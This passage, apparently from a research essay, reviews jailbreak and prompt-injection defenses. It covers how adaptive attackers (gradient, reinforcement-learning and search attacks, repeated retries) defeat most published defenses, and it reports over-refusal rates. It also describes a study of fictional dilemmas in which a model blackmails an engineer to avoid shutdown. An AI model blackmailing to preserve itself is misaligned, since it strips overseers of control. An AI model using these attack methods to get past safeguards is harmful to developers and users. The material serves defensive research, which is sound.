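For encoded requests, this comes close to withholding a whole attack class. *Jailbroken* attributes such attacks to mismatched generalization, and a model that reasons can counter them by translating the request into plain language, where the rules apply. But the designers knew about these attacks, and the model had probably seen both the languages and the encodings in earlier training. It also had to recognize the harm after decoding the request. An attack that hides the harm in a plausible story, or spreads it across several sessions, may contain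 nothing to decode.

Deliberative alignment doesn't solve the problem of combined techniques either. Shida and colleagues used them to jailbreak gpt-oss-20b, whose training included deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in models trained this way to the base model, the version before safety training. If that is right, the training adds reasoning without removing the base model's unsafe tendencies, and an attack that gets past the reasoning may bring them back.

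*Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) makes the safety judgment more explicit. The model assesses the request and its own response at each step of its reasoning, then writes a special marker that shows whether the response is safe so far. Further training teaches it to tell safe exchanges from unsafe ones and choose the right marker. The method made various jailbreaks succeed less often, but the tests covered only existing attack methods.

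### How far safety training carries over

Some of the clearest evidence on generalization comes from a different safety problem, in which models misbehave on their own initiative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The study compared training on cases like the test with training on very different ones, which jailbreak studies seldom do. The results bear only indirectly on jailbreaks, because no attacker was trying to fool the model.

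Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test, but misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 percent. Yet training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits; the model had learned to handle new instances of one kind of situation.

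The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own. This training reduced misbehavior on the original test as much as the larger set had, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and it also improved the audit results. The training examples contained no situations of the type tested, so the improvement had to carry over from something quite different.

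The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered a great deal. In one step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, barely better than without the training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that explanations affect what a model learns from examples. They trained models on documents about the models' intended principles before the main alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described.

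These findings favor teaching reasons over collecting more attacks, but Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak. A model may also need different things to handle a blackmail dilemma and a jailbreak. In the dilemma, the wrong action is fairly obvious and the model has to care about avoiding it, whereas in a good jailbreak, the model may not realize that anything is wrong.

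Training models directly on successful attacks has given mixed results. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that the protection didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code, which was one reason they turned to classifiers. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in software work without training on any attacks in that area. OpenAI trained on a much larger and more varied set of attacks, which may explain the difference, but the two projects also dealt with different kinds of attack.

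A comparison of released models in *Teaching Claude Why* also suggests that direct training can have a narrow effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in that test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The scenarios in those tests stayed the same however the model responded, but a jailbreaker can keep changing the situation until the model fails.

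## Attackers who adapt to the defense

An attacker who gets a refusal can change the attack and try again, and the best change depends on how the defense works. Security researchers therefore assume that the attacker knows the design. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. The same reasoning applies to language models because researchers publish their defenses, anyone can download an open model and practice on it, and an attacker can learn a good deal about a hidden defense from what it refuses.

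*PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker. A defense-adaptive attacker knows the defense and plans around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker sends an attack, observes the result and revises. A determined attacker will do both, but a test may include only one.

### Why a fixed test says little

A static evaluation measures an average, while an attacker needs only one attack that works. Let *s*(*a*, *g*) be 1 if attack *a* obtains the forbidden goal *g* and 0 if it doesn't. With *m* fixed attacks and *n* goals, the two rates are

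static rate = (1/*mn*) Σ_g Σ_a *s*(*a*, *g*)

adaptive rate = (1/*n*) Σ_g maxₐ *s*(*a*, *g*)

The adaptive rate is the maximum over every attack the attacker can find within some budget, including attacks nobody had written when the defense came out. It can be close to 1 even when the static rate is close to 0.

*SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak defenses, reports results for nine fixed attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with a self-evaluation defense. Their success rates averaged 17.8 percent but ranged from zero to 44 percent. Even without a new attack, an attacker who knew only which of the nine worked best would succeed more than twice as often as the average suggests.

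Some new defenses have still been tested only against static attacks. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, September 2026) presents a defense that disrupts jailbreaks by inserting punctuation into the prompt. It involves no self-reflection; an automated search learned where the punctuation should go. Across 33 open models under attack, the share of responses that mostly or fully answered the harmful request fell from 49.8 to 26.9 percent, and answers to ordinary questions became only slightly worse. The training prompts differed from the test prompts, but both used the same 22 attack methods, so the attacks in the test were not unseen even in the weakest sense.

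The paper acknowledges that it tests only attackers who don't know a defense is there, and it claims no robustness against attackers who know the exact rule. The attack that held up best against AlcaTRAz finds its wording by automated search, which an adaptive attacker could run again with the defense in place.

### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations ran the best-known adaptive test. They released the results in October 2025 and published them at USENIX Security in 2026. For each of 12 published defenses, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

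All the attacks follow the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring the results and revising the most promising ones. The gradient attack uses a model's internals to decide which words to change. The reinforcement learning attack trains an attacking model on its own successes and gives it the part of the paper that explains the defense. The search attack has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

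| Defense | What it does | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted and untrusted text apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that an optimizer wrote | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful internal activity | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
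| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76–95% |

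The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defenses were near zero. MetaSecAlign's rate, for example, rose from 2 percent on a static benchmark to 96 percent under adaptive attacks. The attacks on the four detectors in the table used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues report success rates for static attacks as low as 1 percent, but the defenses probably contributed little to that figure. Spotlighting's 1 percent comes from a model with MetaSecAlign's training, which had a rate of only 5 percent without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the static rate only from 30 to 28 percent, and it raised the median number of queries before the attacker's first success only from 13 to 14.

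The search attack beat MELON 76 percent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without being told that the defense existed. Full knowledge of the defense raised that to 95 percent. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but with it Gemini completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent with no defense.

The underlying model mattered too. Static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defense. The search attack succeeded 75 percent of the time without an added defense and 47 percent of the time with Spotlighting. With about 80 scenarios in the test, that drop is probably too large to be chance, so Spotlighting may help some models. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

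People did better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while for each scenario at least one contestant succeeded. The contestants weren't told which defenses were in place. But the comparison favors them because it compares the combined results of as many as several hundred people with a single run of the search. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75 percent, only slightly more than the search.

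A defense can also fail in this sense while stopping nearly all attempts. In one contest scenario, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without a defense, and 0.4 percent succeeded with MELON. That reduction would matter against someone who gets only a few tries, but much less against a crowd or a program that can keep trying.

Most of these successes did not need a new attack class. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks that the search produced, though they describe this as an impression "at a glance" rather than a systematic classification. Designers can therefore anticipate an attack class correctly and still fail to stop it, as happened with some breaches of Constitutional Classifiers.

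### Whether the result extends to self-reflection

None of the 12 defenses prompts a model to imagine threats, so applying the result to Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation (ASE) is an inference, though there are good reasons to make it. ASE works by prompting, like three of the defenses that failed, and the attacker's text stays in the model's context at every step. The 12 defenses use quite different mechanisms, yet nearly all of them failed badly, so a shared weakness seems more likely than separate design errors. Almost all of them rely on a neural network to process text that the attacker controls, and so does self-reflection.

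But ASE writes a new analysis for each query, so a revised attack produces a revised analysis. Prompting defenses such as Spotlighting add the same kind of instruction to every prompt, which lets an attacker search for wording that defeats it. ASE's changing analysis could make it harder to find an attack that works reliably, but it could also add randomness that a patient attacker exploits by sending the same prompt several times.

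The type of attack also matters, because a self-check has more to detect in a jailbreak than in a prompt injection. Ten of the 12 defenses faced prompt injections, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers faced jailbreaks. Neither of those two asks a model to read its finished answer and judge it. However, Circuit Breakers, like a self-check, targets the harm rather than the way a request is disguised, and it failed every time.

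ASE would probably do much worse against an attack tailored to it than in its published tests, and testing its claim to withstand informed attackers requires such an attack. The size of the drop is hard to estimate from defenses that work differently.

### Adaptive attacks on models that check themselves

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) gives more direct evidence because one of its defenses includes a self-check. This defense combines three older methods. It marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and then has the model reread its answer in a new context. If the model judges the answer harmful, the user gets a refusal.

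For each of 300 harmful goals, the study compares one attempt from a fixed benchmark with up to ten attempts by Mistral 7B, which revises its prompt after each failure.

| Defense | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
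| Layered defense | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defense had the lowest failure rate in every column, although its lead over the self-reminder on Llama under adaptive attack could be chance. On Qwen, the layered defense's failure rate more than quadrupled once the attacker could retry. On Llama, Spotlighting and the self-reminder had nearly the same failure rate in the fixed test, but Spotlighting failed about twice as often under adaptive attack.

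Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from having more attempts rather than from reading the replies. In a sample of 100 goals, the attacker beat the layered defense on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If every attempt had an independent 9.7 percent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on 64 percent of goals after ten attempts. The actual rate was lower, probably because the defended model resists some requests almost every time.

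Bayoumi and colleagues also estimated how much the self-check contributes, though only on the fixed test. Marking the message and adding the reminder reduced Qwen's rate to 18.3 percent, and the self-check reduced it to 9.7 percent. On Llama, the self-check reduced the rate from 6 to 4 percent. They attribute Qwen's weaker protection under adaptive attack to its poorer judgment of its own output.

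The whole defense raised refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 percent on Llama. Refusals of truly unsafe requests barely changed, so Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the defense doesn't work just by refusing more. But those rates were already 88.5 and 96.5 percent, so they had little room to rise. The self-check itself caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. *SoK* similarly reports over-refusal of 5.2 percent for self-evaluation and 22 percent for a self-reminder. Judging an answer seems to cause fewer wrongful refusals than telling the model beforehand to be careful.

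An earlier version of the layered defense applied its protection only when a classifier flagged a prompt as risky. The classifier labeled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts safe, and those prompts accounted for 73 percent of the successful attacks. This supports examining every query, as ASE does.

These rates are lower bounds on what a serious attacker could achieve, because the attacker tested was a small, old model with ten attempts and no information about which defense it faced.

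The strength of the attacker also greatly affects the results of tests of deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* reports that, compared with ordinary instruction training, deliberative alignment reduced the success rate of the older PAIR attack from 68 to 18 percent on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 88 to 68 percent on the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

Stronger attackers have done far better against other reasoning models. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained a separate attacking model against each of five reasoning models. Without an added defense, the attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against all five, including gpt-oss-20b, which has deliberative alignment. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90 percent against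 several families of reasoning models, including gpt-oss. Its attacks also worked on two defenses that train models to reason about safety, though the paper still calls this reasoning necessary but not sufficient.

Retrying also works against a model that does a security analyst's job. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviews intrusion alerts and decides which to dismiss. An attacking model saw only the verdicts. Of the 27 attacks that the reviewer had not dismissed when there was no interference, the attacker got 22 percent dismissed on the first try and 56 percent within eight tries, though the sample is small. The reviewer called the case malicious on most attempts, so a defender who tracked verdicts might notice the probing before it succeeded.

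A simple instruction to self-check can fail even when the attacker doesn't adapt. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested an instruction to verify that an answer doesn't adopt injected preferences or commands. On GPT-4o mini, injected content influenced 75 percent of answers with or without the instruction. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 70 to 80 percent with the instruction, which the paper presents as evidence that self-reflection can backfire. But that increase is only two answers in 20 runs per condition, so it could easily be chance. The GPT-4o mini result is more reliable because it comes from 100 runs per condition.

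### Whether more reasoning helps

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers, and a developer can let it write more. If this made the model harder to attack in general, it might protect against attack classes that nobody had anticipated. OpenAI tested the idea on two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in January 2025. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, explain its appeal by comparing it with adversarial training, which looks for a model *f* that minimizes

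E[max_{*t* ∈ *T*} *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)]

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the right response, and *L* measures how far the model's response is from the right one. Each *t* is an attack that changes the request without changing the right response, and *T* is the set of attacks used in training. The developer minimizes the average error under the worst attack in *T*. An unseen attack class lies outside *T*, so training gives no assurance about it. Extra reasoning doesn't require the developer to specify *T*.

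Zaremba and colleagues did not adversarially train the models on the tasks they studied or tell them anything about the attacks. In one group of tests, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite attacker-controlled text meant to elicit a particular wrong answer. Some attacks were static, and others came from a program that could revise its text up to 25 times. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate of the attacks generally fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. In a web browsing task with planted instructions, the success rate reached zero in most settings.

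These tasks are unusually clear, since a sum has one right answer and the model knew which text to ignore. More reasoning helped little against an adaptive attacker seeking help with misuse, such as writing phishing emails, who succeeded within a few attempts regardless. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity. The attacker could often rewrite a request so that answering it no longer broke OpenAI's rules, while the automated grader still counted the answer as harmful. If so, some of the recorded failures weren't failures of robustness. But real jailbreaks often exploit such ambiguity, so cases where more reasoning helps little make up much of what a jailbreak defense has to handle.

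OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. At the three levels in between, the average stayed around 16. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so it is rough. Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which is worthwhile, but attackers still succeeded.

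Zaremba and colleagues say that to respond safely, a model must separate instructions from data, have safety rules that cover the case, know those rules, and apply them to situations unlike those in its training. They think their results show progress only on applying the rules. An unseen attack class could also succeed by exploiting a gap in the rules, which more reasoning about the same rules may not fix.

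Later work on open models agrees with much of this. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning allowance from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As the allowance grew, QwQ-32B went from resisting about 35 percent of the attacks in a static prompt-injection test to resisting about 75 percent. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the models following that direction more closely. More reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests; Qwen3 8B refused about 70 percent of them at every allowance.

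Wu and colleagues dispute OpenAI's optimism about cases where an attacker can read the reasoning. When they counted any harmful or injected text in the reasoning as a failure, R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as its reasoning allowance grew. This measure includes text that never reaches the final answer, and they caution that the practical danger depends on what the attacker wants. The danger is greatest when the reasoning contains a secret or the forbidden information. Hiding the reasoning, as ASE does with its lists, helps, but attackers can sometimes reconstruct it or influence actions the model takes while reasoning.

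More reasoning can also make a model better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning on Qwen-Flash's reasoning mode raised the success rate of one attack from 33 to 66 percent on banking tasks, and the rate rose in nearly all the other scenarios. Zaremba and colleagues noticed that when a model was reasoning very little, a small increase sometimes helped the attacker before further increases helped the defender.

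Reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model recognize an attack, either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that every model it compared classified attack prompts better with reasoning mode off. The reasoning allowance was small (1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude, and the low setting for GPT models), so a larger one might have changed the result.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are close to the model's training data, which could reconcile some of these findings. A model could handle a new combination of familiar parts by reasoning about it, but would gain less from reasoning about an attack made of unfamiliar parts. If this is right, extra reasoning offers the least protection against the attack classes that differ most from what the model has seen.

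### Defenses that held up better

Some defenses that rely less on the model's deliberation have survived adaptive tests reasonably well. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell trained models so that a disguised harmful request produces nearly the same internal activity as the plain request, measured just before the model begins to reason. A model that would refuse the plain request should then also refuse the disguised one. They used only about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests for each model.

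On jailbreaks, this reduced the adaptive attacker's success from nearly 100 percent to near zero on three of the five models. The protection didn't seem to depend on good reasoning. In one example, Shah and colleagues replaced a trained model's reasoning with text that stated a decision to comply, and the model still refused. The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few points.

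The method based on internal activity was less successful against prompt injection. It failed 37 percent of the time on gpt-oss-20b and offered little protection on a small Gemma model. The gpt-oss-20b results also show a static test favoring the defense that did worse under adaptive attack. On one static benchmark, an alternative that trained the model on its outputs failed 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 29.6 percent for the method based on internal activity. Under adaptive attack, the alternative failed 57.4 percent of the time, which was worse than the method based on internal activity.

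Restricting what an agent can do avoids the need to recognize every attack. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted material, because attacks on these defenses were guaranteed to fail in most of the study's scenarios. Such defenses suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using attackers who know the policy to test defenses that control an agent's actions, including some who try to persuade a person to approve a harmful action.

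*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) presents a counterexample to the pattern in Nasr and colleagues' results. Its defense checks whether each piece of incoming information is the kind of thing its source should provide. On a food delivery site, for example, a restaurant may describe its dishes, but it has no authority to state its own customer rating. A language model makes the judgment when a simple rule can't. Because the defense compares the information with what legitimate content would look like, it doesn't need a list of possible attacks.

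After each failure, the attacker could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defense and then revise the attack. Even so, the attacks' average success rate across six sets of tasks fell from 84.7 to 2.3 percent, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. This result is much better than any in the study by Nasr and colleagues, though the attacks differed. Kariyappa and colleagues tested their own defense with a method based on PAIR, and the attacker could change only one part of what the agent read.

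The approach also depends on clear expectations, much as anomaly detectors work better when normal activity is narrow. A restaurant's description has a limited purpose, and an agent that opens an email to find a login code can predict roughly what the email should contain. A user's question to a chatbot can be about almost anything, so the same check would have much weaker expectations to compare a jailbreak against.

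## Learning a new attack class after its first use

A developer who fails to foresee a new attack class can still notice it early and train a filter on the first examples. But this only works after someone has used the attack, and the filter has to learn the whole class from very few examples.

### A dated collection of jailbreaks

To measure how quickly a defense goes out of date, researchers need attacks in the order they appeared. In April 2025, Piet and colleagues released JailbreaksOverTime, a collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023.

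Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 usable exploits and a record of the votes from archived copies of the site. The archives did not show how often people used each exploit, so the researchers simulated usage by drawing ten exploits at random for each day. About half the draws favored the exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known, and the rest favored those whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. The researchers then paired each drawn exploit with its own harmful request, which produced 3,000 jailbreaks.

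The other 900 come from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Its labels were too unreliable for training a detector, so the researchers relabeled it, largely by hand. The harmless requests are real messages to a chatbot, taken from the WildChat collection.

The exploits are therefore real, but how often most of them occur is an educated guess. Because the 3,000 simulated jailbreaks draw on only 76 exploits, nearly all of them reuse an earlier exploit with a new request. The researchers also dated each JailbreakChat exploit from the day its votes peaked, when many people already knew about it. Average results on this collection mostly show how well a detector handles exploits already in circulation. They show little about how well it handles a new one on its first day.

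### What retraining recovered

Piet and colleagues trained a detector, based on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of the collection. As its miss rate rose over the following months, they tried to keep it current without paying anyone to label new prompts. Each week, they had the detector label that week's prompts, treated those labels as correct, added the prompts to the training data, and trained a new detector for the next week.

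The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught under different conditions.

| Initial training data | Retraining | False alarm rate | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

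When the detector started with a month of labeled data and was updated weekly, its own labels worked as well as human ones and cut the miss rate from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent. When it started with only a week of data and then went two months between updates, its own labels did not help, while human labels still worked nearly perfectly. Retraining evidently depends on correct labels for the new attacks.

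Piet and colleagues expect self-training to fail on an entirely new technique because the detector learns from its own labels. If it recognizes 98 of every 100 jailbreaks, the two wrong labels do little damage. But if it recognizes only ten, it labels the other 90 harmless, and retraining on those labels teaches it to let the attack through.

An attacker could also cause this on purpose by sending many prompts that the detector narrowly accepts. Axelsson had a similar concern, that attackers might teach an anomaly detector to treat their activity as normal. Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, so their results don't cover this kind of attack.

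### Testing what a suspected attack can do

Something other than the detector therefore has to find the first examples of a new technique. Piet and colleagues propose a separate monitor that ignores what a jailbreak looks like and tests whether it works. It runs after the model has answered:

1. A moderation tool checks the answer. If the answer looks harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the suspected exploit from the harmful request and replaces the request with a blank.
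3. The software fills the blank with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small test model.
4. If the test model's answers contain at least five different types of harm, the monitor flags the exploit as a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm, rather than harmful answers, prevents a common overcount. When a prompt is very long, the test model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one ten times. All ten answers are harmful in the same way, so the prompt scores only one.

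The monitor caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that obtained a harmful answer and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless requests. The retrained detector did better, catching 99.8 percent of all jailbreaks at the same false alarm rate. But the monitor did better on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods absent from the collection. Among the GCG attacks that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79 percent and the detector 14 percent. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51 and 10 percent.

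This is good evidence that a test of an attack's effects generalizes to new techniques better than a classifier that reads only the prompt. But both methods were public, and Piet and colleagues had such attacks in mind when they built the monitor, so this doesn't test it on classes unknown to its designers. They also used well-known jailbreaks to choose the ten harmful requests, although the monitor, like Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, doesn't train on any jailbreaks.

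The monitor looks for exploits that work with almost any harmful request, so it will tend to miss a jailbreak written for a single purpose. It would also miss many prompt injections at the first step, because the answer looks harmless. Piet and colleagues attribute the missed GCG and AutoDAN attacks to the second step, where the language model had trouble isolating an exploit that was partly gibberish.

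The monitor has a false alarm rate of 1 percent, so it may be better for alerting human analysts than for triggering automatic retraining, as Piet and colleagues suggest. An analyst who confirmed a new technique could add correctly labeled examples to the detector's training data.

### Many variants from one real attack

An analyst may have only one or two examples to add. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn each one into many. The model reads a real jailbreak, summarizes its strategy, and writes a new prompt that applies it to a different harmful goal. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy, then trained a filter on the results and on an equal number of harmless requests. The filter reads each prompt before the main model does.

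They tested the method on three main models from 2023 and 2024, using six attack strategies, including coded messages and conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic. The filter was trained on variants of a single observed example of each strategy. Averaged over the three models, it reduced the success rate of further attacks in the same form by 99.6 percent, and that of unfamiliar variants by 93.6 percent. Of every 1,000 attacks that used to succeed, about four would still get through if they took the same form as the example, or about 64 if they were unfamiliar variants.

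An "unfamiliar variant" is a modest change to a known strategy. For example, the training examples of coded messages used two simple codes, and the unfamiliar ones used Morse code. The unfamiliar version of the gradual conversation encoded the user's messages, but the filter had already trained on coded messages from another strategy. The 93.6 percent therefore measures how well a filter handles other variants of a class after it has seen an example. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether learning five strategies helps against a sixth.

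Another filter needs less compute. It uses text patterns that a language model writes to match the observed attacks and their variants. With one example of each attack strategy, the patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15. They were considerably less effective against unfamiliar variants, just as a narrow rule in the intrusion detector Snort misses a rewritten exploit.

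Training the filter on more variants greatly reduced successful attacks. When the filter was trained only on the observed examples, repeated to fill the training set, 12 percent of attacks succeeded across familiar and unfamiliar forms. With 1,000 attempts to write variants per strategy, about 1.3 percent succeeded. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced successful attacks by around 40 percent, though the results didn't improve steadily with model strength.

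The trained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. But those requests and the harmless training examples both came from WildChat, which Peng and colleagues think partly explains the good result. The test requests had also been screened for inappropriate content, so they probably included few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A filter that has just trained on thousands of coded prompts might well refuse a harmless puzzle written in code.

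*Rapid Response* and Constitutional Classifiers both train on model-written variants of known attack techniques. The main difference is that Constitutional Classifiers train on these variants before release, while *Rapid Response* adds them after an attack.

### Seeded and unaided imagination

*Rapid Response* and Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation (ASE) both use a language model to generate possible attacks. *Rapid Response* starts from an attack that has already worked, which removes two of the main weaknesses of a list generated without a real example.

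An unaided model may almost never produce an attack of the right class. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance on each attempt, a thousand attempts would yield about one example on average, and the 12 percent result suggests that a filter needs many more. With a real example to imitate, the model could fail half the time and still produce 500 from the same number of attempts. It does fail fairly often. In one published variant, a request that should have been about a bomb asks for a household device that gives a warning signal.

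The other problem is that nobody knows which of an unaided model's attack ideas would work. A real attack has already worked, and although some of its variants may not, they resemble it. Peng and colleagues got good results without checking the variants individually.

Models' tendency to produce similar ideas also does less harm when the task is to describe one attack class thoroughly. Such ideas are wasted effort in a search of the whole attack space, but here they are closer to what the developer wants. Too little variety would still leave some variants of the example uncovered.

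Peng and colleagues didn't train the same filter on an equal number of attacks invented without an example, so there is no direct measurement of how much the example adds. The comparison would be easy to run. Training on the seeded variants would probably work much better for a rare class but only slightly better for a well-known one, which a model can recall without an example.

Seeded imagination can't produce the first example of an attack class. That example has to come from an attacker, a hired tester or an automated search such as GPT-Red, which found a new kind of prompt injection by testing its attempts on a target. If a tester or a search finds it first, the developer can generate variants and train the filter on them before anyone is harmed. The filter then protects against an attack that is new to the outside world, without the model or the designers having to predict it from nothing.

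### The cost of learning late

If an attacker finds an attack class before the defender does, its first uses succeed. Peng and colleagues accept this and argue that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs many exchanges with a jailbroken model to do serious damage. They say that relying only on rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer could cause substantial harm. For example, a company can tolerate a few more scam letters while it updates a filter, but the update can't retract instructions for a biological weapon that the model has already given.

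The developer also has to notice the attack. If the monitor catches 51 percent of harmful uses, as it did for AutoDAN, someone who uses the attack once has about an even chance of escaping notice. If five people use it and the monitor's mistakes are independent, the chance that all five escape is about 3 percent. Piet and colleagues similarly argue that the monitor will soon catch a technique that becomes popular, even if it misses the first use. This is reassuring for jailbreaks that spread on forums, but much less so for techniques that a skilled attacker keeps private, and that attacker may also be the most able to do harm with them.

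The monitor's mistakes may also be correlated. If it can't separate a particular exploit from its request, it may fail every time someone uses that exploit.

Some attack classes also require more than new training examples. To counter disguised answers, for example, Cunningham and colleagues had to build a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Training on more variants wouldn't have helped a filter that lacked the necessary information. Attackers who know how a response system works may also look for weaknesses in it, a possibility Peng and colleagues leave for further research.

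None of this helps much with a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without the filter. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall existing copies, so a jailbreak that works on one of them will keep working. Those copies have to rely on whatever resistance the developer built in before release.

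### How Anthropic responded in 2026

The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 shows this cycle at a frontier developer. The technique could get the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both suspended in mid-June, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Anthropic began restoring access around July 1 with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

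About two weeks is fast compared with the median delay of 146 days that Gascon and colleagues found for intrusion detection rules. But the 99 percent figure is for a technique that Anthropic had already seen. If the classifier follows the pattern in *Rapid Response*, it will be less reliable against altered versions.

The patch was also only one of the reasons the models came back. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (James, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls after tests confirmed that weaker models could do the same thing. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and this was a relatively harmless failure to learn from.

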